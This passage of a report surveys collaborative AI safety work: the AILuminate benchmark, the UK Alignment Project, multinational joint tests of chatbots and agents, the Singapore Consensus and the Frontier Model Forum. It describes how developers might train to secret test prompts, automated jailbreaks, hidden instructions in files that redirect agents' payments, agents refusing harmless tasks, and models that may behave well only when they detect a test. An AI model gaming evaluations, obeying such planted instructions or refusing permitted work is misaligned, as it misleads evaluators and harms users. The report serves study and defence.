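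MLCommons designed the judges to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so they often flag harmless ones as harmful. Ghosh and colleagues argue that these errors affect the grades less because the judges also make them with the reference system. But the errors can still hide real differences. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 harmful replies and the reference gives 30, a ratio of 2, which should earn the chatbot a "Fair". If the judges flag all of these but also 1 per cent of the harmless replies, each system gets about 120 extra violations. The totals become 180 and 150, a ratio of 1.2, and the chatbot gets a "Good". Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can cover more than one grade.

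### Results and use

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the grades of 15 systems tested with version 1.0. None was Excellent, four were Very Good, eight were Good, two were Fair and one was Poor. The Very Good systems were two of Anthropic's Claude models, Google's small open model Gemma 2 and one of Microsoft's Phi models. OpenAI's GPT-4o was Good. Mistral Large was Fair alone but Good with a filter on its output, so the benchmark can detect the effect of a simple safety measure. The Poor system was an older open model that MLCommons included as a control because its developer had done less to make it safe.

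Since then MLCommons has added more languages and models. Version 1.1, released in February 2025, added French, according to TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*. In May 2025 MLCommons announced a trial version in Chinese and a partnership with Nasscom, India's technology trade association, on tests in Hindi (MLCommons, 2025). Across the AILuminate family, 109 models have now been tested, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. People from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have taken part in the MLCommons working group.

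It is less clear whether developers use the benchmark to make their models safer. MLCommons can test a public model without its developer changing anything, and it does not appear to have named a company that delayed or altered a model because of a grade. More broadly, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that, by March 2024, developers of leading models had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018.

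*HELM Safety* showed that a small team could compare the safety of different companies' models without a large consortium. Its six authors, three of whom also worked on AILuminate, tested 24 models on five existing benchmarks and published their results a month before AILuminate's launch. The consortium behind AILuminate mainly added thousands of new, secret prompts and a set of definitions that many companies had helped to write.

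Companies may come to use those definitions when buying AI systems. In February 2026 MLCommons announced a programme to assess the reliability of AI products, backed by Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG (MLCommons, 2026). If customers start asking for a good grade, developers will have a commercial reason to care about the test, but also more reason to cheat on it.

### Training to the test

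A developer that knows the test prompts can train its model to refuse them, which raises its grade without making the model much safer. MLCommons tries to prevent this mainly through secrecy. It has published only a tenth of the practice prompts, keeps the official ones confidential, and doesn't disclose which models act as judges or how it combines their verdicts. None of the systems in the first round had been exposed to the official prompts, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve. If a model does much better on the old prompts than on the reserved ones, its developer may have trained it on the old ones.

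MLCommons also bars developers from tuning a model to refuse the benchmark's topics selectively, and it requires the version they advertise to have the same safety features as the one it tested. It can publicly correct false claims and permanently ban a system.

These defences have gaps. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, MLCommons has to send the secret prompts to those servers, where the developer could record them. Ghosh and colleagues list this as one way the benchmark could fail. MLCommons also relies partly on developers' own declarations to check that they follow the rules. Some developers support its work, and companies that sponsored version 1.0 could choose to have their systems included.

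Secrecy also hinders research, since outsiders can't examine the official prompts or find out why the judges make mistakes. TREC avoids this problem by writing new queries for each round and publishing them with the judgments afterward. This is practical with 50 queries, but AILuminate would need 12,000 new prompts in each language to do the same.

### Measuring what members can agree on

A group that works by consensus may test the problems its members can define easily and leave out harder ones that matter more. In AILuminate's category for specialised advice, for example, a chatbot that gives medical or legal advice passes if it adds a warning to consult a professional. Hundreds of people can agree on whether a reply contains that warning. But MLCommons tells its raters not to consider whether the advice is correct, so dangerously wrong advice counts as safe if it includes the warning.

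Version 1.0 also left out bias, which Ghosh and colleagues call a challenging hazard. A later project began with a narrow part of it, gender stereotypes in American English. Its members write pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender and compare the tone of the replies.

MLCommons acknowledges that the AILuminate benchmark covers only part of AI safety and presents the standard as a minimum for all models in all regions. Although an international team wrote the standard, it follows American cultural norms, and MLCommons held no public comment period. A wide membership evidently doesn't guarantee that the result reflects a wide range of views.

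AILuminate's most important omission for technical safety research may be skilled attackers. Version 1.0 tests only single questions from users with little or moderate knowledge. In a study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval let software revise its attacks on a model after each attempt, and the success rate rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds. Attacks that worked on one model often did less well on another, so a fixed list of prompts may be a poor way to compare how well models resist attack. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) also criticises AILuminate and other tests for using single questions, though Cisco sells security products and benefits from concern about such attacks.

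MLCommons has responded with a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It reports that none of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test. The draft version still uses single questions, and MLCommons warns that the benchmark's judges make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons also withholds the models' names, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them.

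A broader group of contributors can fill some of the other gaps because, as in TREC's pools, people who approach the task differently find failures that others miss. For Hindi, MLCommons' usual suppliers relied partly on machine translation, so it also asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 2,000 prompts with help from social workers, psychologists and journalists. An African competition collected more than 42,000 attempts to make a model misbehave in eight languages. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that 320 people took part and that the organisers selected 4,216 valid tests from their attempts.

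A smaller partnership may be better suited to testing for specialised dangers. The company Scale AI and CAISI, which the government has renamed CAISSI, built a test of 600 chemistry questions that could be asked for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 leading models, which usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The work required expert chemists and questions that were new to the models, but it did not require a consortium of a hundred organisations.

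## The Alignment Project: pooling money for research grants

The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and runs it. Governments, companies and philanthropies provide the money, and researchers anywhere in the world can apply for it, whereas members of the US AI consortium pay for their own research. Only the project's backers resemble a consortium, because the researchers are ordinary grant recipients. The project funds research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and control (stopping systems that attempt something harmful).

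### Sixteen backers

The project began with just over £15 million. Besides the institute, the first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the British research funders UKRI and ARIA, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Six more joined in February 2026, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute, and the total rose to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about $36 million, or roughly 125 times the most the US consortium could collect in annual fees.

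OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The institute's announcement gives no figures for the other partners, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft, for example, gave millions or a token sum. The backers themselves can probably see who is free-riding, since there are only 16 of them.

The backers mainly share the call for proposals and the work of reviewing them. A researcher can therefore reach many funders with one application, and a funder doesn't have to find its own reviewers. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI gave the institute's existing pool of reviewed proposals as one reason for contributing. The backers don't put all their money into one account, however. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which the institute belongs, warns in its standard grant agreement that other funders may use separate agreements with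 different terms.

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects the institute announced, the average would be £450,000. Grantees can also get advice from the institute's researchers and, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported, computing from AWS and Anthropic. Companies may instead receive venture capital in return for a share of the business.

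The project has held only one round of grants so far. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, the UK AI Security Institute said on the project's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It had announced no new backers since February. This uncertainty matters most to researchers from other fields, who may hesitate to move into alignment if they can't count on a second grant.

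### Who writes the agenda

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute wrote the list of research topics. It starts from two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to build systems that don't attempt them. The institute's *Our priority research areas* breaks these down into questions for particular disciplines, so that an economist or a cryptographer can go straight to the part that uses their skills.

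Staff at the UK AI Security Institute chose areas that they thought the AI safety community "currently underrates" (*The Alignment Project Research Agenda*). Some areas have more detail because the institute's teams or their collaborators had worked on them (*The Alignment Project by UK AISI*). Many of the questions concern scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. A judge may find it easier to recognise an error after an opponent points it out than to find it alone.

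This explains the interest in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires. Complexity theorists have long studied how a checker with little computing power can verify the claims of a far more powerful system. If their proofs carried over to AI, a person might be able to check work they could not have done themselves.

Seven outside advisers guide the project. They include Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at Berkeley, Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research. Researchers can also propose topics not on the list, and the institute refers them to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood for ideas.

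### How a proposal becomes a project

Applicants first submitted a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and 200 on the budget. In the first review, the institute's own researchers, whom it calls research sponsors, judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, innovation and practical use, and on whether the team could deliver.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team had about four weeks to improve its proposal with help from a research sponsor. To avoid favouritism, sponsors did not sit on the expert panel that assessed the full applications. A selection board made the final decisions and funded 60 projects.

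About 7 per cent of applicants succeeded. The first stage eliminated roughly 700 proposals, and the second eliminated 41 of the remaining 101. The institute's researchers made most of the rejections, based on about 1,200 words per proposal, and had planned to finish within about a week of the deadline. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so teams rejected in the first stage learned little from applying, though unsuccessful finalists could still learn from the process.

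The funders had more say in the second stage. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". A company could therefore decline to pay for a proposal that the panel liked, though another funder could still support it.

Under the British government's agreement, grantees own what they produce, but DSIT gets a free, permanent licence to use it to support other projects, and may publish it or let others use it. Researchers keep more control than under the US consortium's agreement, where inventions go into the public domain and members wait for NIST to publish first.

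Funded researchers may not always be free to publish their results. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute said that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project, and advised applicants to check before releasing results. Investors in a start-up, for example, might want to keep a method for preventing harmful behaviour secret, which would make it much less useful than if other companies could read about it.

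Grantees report every month, and the government pays them after they have done the work. Either side can end the government's agreement with 30 working days' notice. These terms give the funder far more control than NIST has over a consortium member that only promised "reasonable efforts". They also suit research with predictable milestones better than mathematics, where a team may spend months on a proof that fails.

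### What some of the grantees study

The 60 projects are in eight countries, though applications came from 42. Their fields include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are among the clearest examples of grantees from outside AI safety. Their earlier work was largely on mechanism and information design, which study how rules and information affect people's choices. In a standard example, an auctioneer sells to the highest bidder but charges the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them.

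Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues want to find similar rules for AI systems. One of their subjects is memory. An employer can't easily repeat a test of whether an employee will steal, because the employee remembers it, but a developer can erase an AI system's memory and run the same test again. The economists hope to learn when erasing memory helps people control a system, and how much less useful it makes the system.

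Eva Silverstein, best known as a theoretical physicist, and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, are studying the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Today's optimisers produce capable models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Some may behave well in training for the wrong reasons. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If researchers knew that training would reach one kind of solution 80 per cent of the time and another kind 20 per cent, they could try to shift the odds towards the better one. The project will test the method on larger models and examine whether its predictability gives researchers any practical control.

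Other projects at Stanford are closer to existing AI research. Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. With John Duchi and Ramesh Johari, he is also studying what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, but a rater paid by the task might simply choose the shorter answer.

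Three researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, are investigating whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them. A model that can detect a test might behave well only during the test, which would make a good grade on a benchmark such as AILuminate meaningless. The grant pays for five people to work on this full time for two years (ELLIS Institute, 2026). Three grants of that size would pay for 15 full-time researchers, about as much labour as the US consortium might get from all its members' part-time help.

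The institute does not appear to have announced any results from the 60 projects yet, but it announced the awards only in February 2026 and recommended that most projects last between six months and two years. Every grantee has to submit a final report on findings and outcomes, so the institute will eventually have a fuller record than NIST has published for its consortium, though it has not promised to make the reports public.

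### Would they have done the work anyway?

The institute intended the grants to draw new people into safety research. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving (2025), wrote that a core theme was getting more experts in complexity theory and other theoretical fields to work on safety, "including people who have not worked in the space before". He posted this on a forum for users of Lean, software for checking mathematical proofs, where he could reach mathematicians who might not read AI safety websites. The institute also planned an invitation-only conference in London for October 2025.

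The institute was more open to experts from other fields than to beginners. It welcomed applicants who were "just beginning to explore" alignment, but told career changers that they were unlikely to succeed without evidence that they had delivered relevant work. An established economist could provide this more easily than a software engineer who wanted to become a researcher.

The case that a grant made new work possible varies a lot between projects. Bergemann and Morris would certainly have continued to do economics without the grant, but they probably wouldn't have done this project. The case is mixed for Silverstein because her optimiser already existed, but the grant may have paid for larger experiments and for studying whether the method helps with alignment. The case is weakest for LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded. It received a grant for its Scientist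 AI, a system meant to be safe by design. Developing this system is central to LawZero's work, so it would presumably have done so anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

The later backers increased the number of grants. At the average size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects and the additional £12 million for the other 27. OpenAI's share alone would cover about 12, and the company said its money would go to proposals that had already passed review. The field as a whole may have gained less than the fund did, because OpenAI might otherwise have supported outside research in another way, such as through the AI Safety Fund, which several frontier developers already financed.

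The rejected finalists would make the best comparison group. All 101 finalists had passed the first review and received help from a research sponsor, so comparing the 60 winners with the 41 losers would mostly measure the effect of the grant. Suppose that after two years 50 winners have completed their projects, and 20 losers have completed theirs with money from elsewhere. At the losers' rate, about 29 winners would have finished without a grant, so the grants would account for at most 21 of the 50 completed projects. The true number would probably be lower, because the panel presumably chose the better teams.

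Evaluators could reduce that bias by comparing teams just above and just below the panel's cutoff, which should be of similar quality. With only 41 unsuccessful teams, though, they might have fewer than ten on each side. They could also count how many people in each group still work on alignment a year after the grants end. For the economists and physicists on these teams, this would be more informative than a count of papers, because economists who study science have found that changing a researcher's direction takes a great deal of money. Nobody appears to have made these comparisons, and most of the outcomes are still to come. The institute could prepare now by keeping the panel's scores and asking rejected finalists what they did next.

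### Whether companies can shape the research

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all sell AI systems and help pay for research into how such systems might fail. They could influence this research without asking for a particular result. The institute might avoid topics that would embarrass a company whose next donation it wants, or researchers might propose what they guess the companies would like.

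OpenAI responds that its funding does not "create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process". The timing supports this, since the company joined after the agenda was public and experts had reviewed the proposals, which left it little opportunity to influence the first round. However, Anthropic and AWS were backers from the beginning, and the rule that lets each funder use its own criteria applies to every backer. OpenAI's assurance covers only its own conduct, and nothing in the published rules would stop another backer from behaving differently.

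Personal connections are another possible source of influence. Zico Kolter, one of the seven advisers, sits on OpenAI's board. Bengio is also an adviser, and LawZero's grant shows that the problem isn't limited to companies. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest throughout the review, and it did not list the advisers among the people who choose projects. But advisers who help set a fund's direction can improve their own approach's chances without voting on any proposal. The conflict-of-interest clause in the government's grant agreement binds the grantees, not the funders or advisers.

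The agenda shows little sign of corporate control. A company looking for cheap help with its products would be unlikely to start with complexity theory. OpenAI argues that outsiders should do exploratory work that doesn't fit any one company's plans, and the institute's choice of neglected subjects is consistent with that. A sceptic could reply that abstract theory is also the kind of safety research least likely to threaten a company's sales.

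LawZero's project is some evidence against the sceptic's view. In its Scientist AI, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk that it pursues hidden aims. The companies, by contrast, are selling increasingly autonomous agents. If Scientist AI worked well, it would strengthen the argument that they should build something other than autonomous agents.

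A stricter safeguard would be a clause in every backer's agreement that bars funders from blocking or delaying publication for commercial reasons. If The Alignment Project also published what each backer contributed and which projects it paid for, outsiders could check whether companies consistently avoid some kinds of research.

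## Joint testing and agreed research priorities among governments

Governments can also pool staff and expertise instead of money. In May 2024, Gina Raimondo launched a network for joint work on AI safety at a summit in Seoul, and AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union set it up that November. The network's founding statement suggested that members might coordinate research, share resources and develop tests together. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) pointed out that the statement set no specific goals. CSIS expected the members to save money by avoiding duplicate research, but warned that collaboration would take up staff time.

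The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It narrowed its focus to the science of evaluation when it changed its name, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The joint tests changed little because they were already about evaluation. But in its founding statement, the group had promised to advance the science of AI safety in general, which also includes research on making models safer.

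The network's members began with a pilot test, which they ran using two existing software tools, the UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, as Bucknall and colleagues note. The table shows what each member did in the two larger exercises that followed.

| Member | Multilingual test, early 2025 | Test of AI agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran the tests in all ten languages; graded Malay | Led the work on fraud and data leaks; graded Hindi |
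| Japan | Helped lead; translated a dataset; graded Japanese | Graded Japanese; checked the English grades |
| Canada | Graded Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu | Graded Farsi; helped analyse the hacking tests |
| Australia | Graded Mandarin | Ran hacking tests; checked the English grades |
| France | Graded French | Graded French; tried other grading instructions |
| Kenya | Graded Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks; helped analyse the hacking tests |
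| South Korea | Graded Korean | Tried other settings and model sizes; helped analyse the hacking tests |
| United Kingdom | Took part | Led the work on hacking |
| European Union | Took part | Ran hacking tests |
| United States | Not listed as a participant | Not listed, but supplied code for a hacking benchmark |

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The multilingual exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and whether a language model can grade the replies. Singapore's institute gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts per language (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Of these, 400 came from AILuminate and the rest from a Japanese dataset about private information and a collection of jailbreaks. Members translated the prompts or corrected machine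 translations, and people fluent in each language graded the replies.

On average, these annotators accepted 85 per cent of one model's replies and 74 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but the gap could be much larger for jailbreaks. Japan's institute found that attacks on one model succeeded 64 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26 per cent in English. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

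Some differences came from the translations. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds more innocent. Another prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute objected that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would help someone break the law there.

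Human graders also disagreed with each other. Asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, the model gave similar answers in English and French, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Such disagreements explained less than a fifth of the mismatches between English and other languages. In the rest, the models gave substantially different replies.

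The language model used as a judge was less reliable. It accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who uses illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi version whose hero had an Afghan name. More often it was too lenient, because it accepted harmful replies that began with a warning. Japanese annotators found 111 of 800 replies to the AILuminate prompts unacceptable. The judge missed 59 of these, and never rejected a reply that the annotators had accepted. MLCommons had designed AILuminate's own judges to err towards rejecting acceptable replies, so the same prompts can produce different safety scores depending on the judge.

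A model can also appear safe because it doesn't understand the question. In one French test, a model had instructions to avoid detailed discussion of space travel, and the user asked it to decode a hidden question about the first crewed moon landing. The model incorrectly decoded this as a question about the world's largest country. Its reply counted as acceptable, although a more capable model might have failed.

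### Testing AI agents

Members published their third joint testing exercise to coincide with a network meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They tested agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot because they act on a user's behalf. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of two sets of tests.

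For the tests on fraud and data leaks, Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent used a large closed model and the other a smaller open one. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others began with a harmless request, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Some tasks could also lead to accidental harm. For example, an agent asked to post the tweets in a file had to notice that one contained a password.

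The agents passed 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks on average. These rates are far below those in the multilingual exercise, although the models and tasks were different. An agent could fail a task without doing any harm, for example by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. About 30 per cent of harmless tasks in English broke down for technical reasons. An agent could also pass a hijacking test simply because it treated the hidden instruction as ordinary text. France's institute concluded that an overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret, and recommended separate figures for each type of task.

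The comparison between languages shows the same problem. When the user's request was harmless, the agents did better in Farsi than in English, even if an attacker had hidden an instruction. Canada's institute attributed this to the agents' weaker grasp of Farsi, since they also failed much more often to use their tools in that language. It expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

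Members reported different figures for the same English tests. Canada reported a pass rate of 57 per cent for the larger model and France reported 60 per cent, perhaps because they treated unclassifiable cases differently. The two judge models' grades differed from those of human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

For the hacking tests, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models, E and F, puzzles from two existing benchmarks, Intercode and the harder Cybench. All three started from the same baseline, then each changed different settings. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In one comparison, the models solved well over half of the Intercode puzzles but only about a tenth of the Cybench ones.

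Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F's changed little. This may be because F's other settings limited it to more probable words. South Korea had also varied the temperature of the larger model in the fraud and leakage tests and found no significant difference. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a setting that is harmless in one test will be harmless in another. The report's summary swaps the two models and attributes the decline to F, which shows how easily such results can be misreported in a large collaboration.

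Other results could save evaluators money. Doubling Model E's allowance of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes, even though the model had often run out of tokens on puzzles it failed. Ten attempts at each puzzle gave little more certainty than five.

The tests also had faults. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A government that looked only at the scores might have underestimated a model's hacking ability.

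### What the institutes could not have learned alone

Singapore's institute could run all the prompts itself, but it needed help to judge whether a Farsi reply that never said "no" was still a refusal, or whether a request was legal in Canada. It could have hired native speakers, as MLCommons hired suppliers, so the need for many languages doesn't prove that a network was necessary. The network's main advantage was that specialists from different governments applied the same rules to the same models and found where the rules were unclear. Their discussions led them to add a category for replies that fitted neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable".

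The hacking results depended less on the network, because one well-staffed institute could have varied the temperature, token limit and tools by itself, though more slowly. Even with the work divided among several institutes, members had time to try only two alternative prompts.

There is good evidence that the exercises changed what members did next. Japan's institute pointed out that graders in the multilingual exercise could see the judge model's verdict, which might have influenced them. In the later agent tests, members put the verdicts on a separate sheet and used two judge models instead of one.

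The agent tests led to new research. Members had noticed that agents sometimes mishandled sensitive data during routine work, without any attack. Singapore and South Korea ran a joint evaluation to study this further, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) cites the network's observation as the reason. This is evidence that the network led to work that would not otherwise have happened, and it is clearer than any NIST has published for its consortium, although it concerns only two institutes.

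The exercises provide much less evidence about the dangers of the most advanced models. Their stated purpose was to improve methods rather than evaluate particular systems. Members mostly used public datasets and open models, which made cooperation easier because nobody had to disclose a secret test or ask a developer for access to an unreleased model.

### What members agreed on in San Diego

Network members met in San Diego in 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to discuss how to evaluate AI. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before designing a test. They also agreed that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report each evaluation separately, and explain the main findings in terms policymakers can understand.

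Members also wanted evaluators to state how uncertain their results are, consider different languages and cultures, and check for faults, for example by reading transcripts. These recommendations match problems that had appeared in the joint tests. An evaluator who read a transcript could see that a model had failed because of a missing file.

The participants also agreed that the conditions of a test should suit its purpose. Evaluators should draw out a model's best performance to learn what a criminal could do with it, but test it under ordinary conditions to learn how reliably it answers a bank's customers. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report different scores for the same model.

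The UK AI Security Institute also listed questions that remained open after discussions with the industry:

- Should every evaluation rest on a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm?
- What should evaluators measure first when they lack money, staff and time?
- How much should they publish if their methods could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability?
- How flexible should a standard report template be?
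- How should they test a complete AI system, with its tools and filters, instead of only the model?

The agreed principles are sensible, but most careful evaluators would probably have accepted them already. The open questions are harder, partly because answering them could require members to give up things such as the secrecy of a test or their own reporting format. The UK, the network's coordinator for 2026, planned to produce more detailed guidance later in the year.

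### The Singapore Consensus

The network's agreement covers how to test AI, but not which safety problems researchers should work on first. Singapore held a conference on that question in April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China does not belong to the network, so the conference included scientists who had not been part of the joint tests. Participants spoke for themselves and did not commit their employers to anything.

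A planning committee of eight scientists prepared a draft before the conference. They started with the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review supported by 33 governments, and combined it with more than a dozen existing lists of research priorities. Participants then commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the draft several times to capture points of broad agreement. This method is quick and builds on earlier work, but it may favour topics that were already on the existing lists.

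Song and colleagues divided the resulting research topics into three areas:

1. **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, such as tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack.
2. **Development** is about building trustworthy systems. Researchers study how to specify what a system should do, design it accordingly, and verify that it meets the specification.
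3. **Control** covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong. In the 2025 edition, it also included research on making society more resilient.

Singapore held a second conference in May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a new edition in July. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, Chinese AI companies that had not appeared on the 2025 list.

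The new edition makes societal resilience a fourth area, because growing misuse and accidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. For example, if developers fail to stop criminals from using AI to find weaknesses in hospital software, research on faster repairs could still help. The contributors also singled out problems that had become more urgent. One was the safety of open models, which they estimated to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Another was that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

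Bengio and colleagues also related the priorities to areas of policy, which shows where more research would help least. For child sexual abuse material, they considered the science comparatively mature and thought the main problems were standardisation, adoption and easily removed safeguards. They also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Developers may need stronger incentives to use those methods, and a list of research topics cannot provide them.

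The contributors hope that the consensus will guide research funding, but its influence would be hard to measure because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, NIST and the UK institute wrote some of the lists that went into the first draft. If one of them later funded research on a topic in the consensus, it might be following its own earlier priorities. The evidence would be stronger if a funder cited the consensus as its reason for supporting a topic it had previously neglected.

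### Research that rival states can share

Scientists from rival countries already work together on AI safety. In 2017 China overtook the UK as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers in the field, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Governments have been more cautious, partly because joint research can expose national secrets. To estimate how easily AI could help someone attack a country's power grid, for example, researchers might need to know the grid's weaknesses.

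Research on verifying claims about AI systems, which Bucknall and colleagues favour, can avoid much of this danger. If two countries agreed to limit the computing power used to train a model, they would need to check each other's claims, but a method for confirming a claimed figure need not reveal how to build a better model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly lets countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of limited resolution.

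Verification still has risks. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre might also learn about its security systems. To guard against sabotage by a dishonest partner, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing checking tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

Shared protocols, such as common definitions of an AI incident, are also relatively safe, because countries can write them using knowledge they already have, without giving anyone access to an AI system.

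Shared infrastructure is riskier because it can serve many purposes. A computing cluster for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. Some infrastructure is less risky, though. Bucknall and colleagues thought that general testing software such as Inspect and Moonshot probably would not expose sensitive information. Rivals could share this software and still keep their most dangerous test questions private.

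The analysis compares the risks of cooperation but not the benefits of particular projects. A shared definition of an incident might be safe to write but achieve little if countries never share information about their incidents. A joint test for biological weapons risks could be much more valuable, but governments would find it far harder to agree on what to disclose.

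## Small groups of leading developers: the Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards body

Large consortia and government networks have to ask frontier developers for information about their models, but the developers can also share it with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 partly for this purpose, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In 2026, three of these six companies began planning a second body, which would set safety standards.

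### How the Forum works

The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, and it does not lobby, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Representatives of the member companies sit on the Forum's board. The Forum works mainly on large-scale dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks.

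For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. In December 2026, a company would need a general-purpose model better than any other already in wide use by December 2025. A bank or a university could join the US consortium, but it would have to train a leading model to join the Forum.

Specialists at the member companies supply much of the Frontier Model Forum's knowledge. The Forum's *Director of Programs*, a job advertisement from late 2025, describes staff who run workshops with these specialists, look for points of agreement, and take a draft through several rounds of review. The staff publish on biological, nuclear and cyber risks, the security of AI models, and the frameworks companies use to manage severe risks.

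The Forum's first technical publication, in October 2023, gave a common definition of red-teaming and a set of case studies. A more ambitious one, which it had released by late November 2026, is a method for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Raters score each jailbreak in four categories:

- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do.
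- **Capability scope:** how wide a range of abilities it unlocks.
- **Ease of deployment:** how easily someone can use it.
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily someone could find it.

A jailbreak that takes an expert a week to set up and yields textbook advice should rank far below one that anybody can paste into a chatbot to get working attack code. Without a common scale, a company might fix the first before the second. The Frontier Model Forum still has to find out whether different raters reach similar scores. It invited public comments on the method until 21 December 2026, after its members had written the first draft without outsiders.

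### What six companies can tell each other

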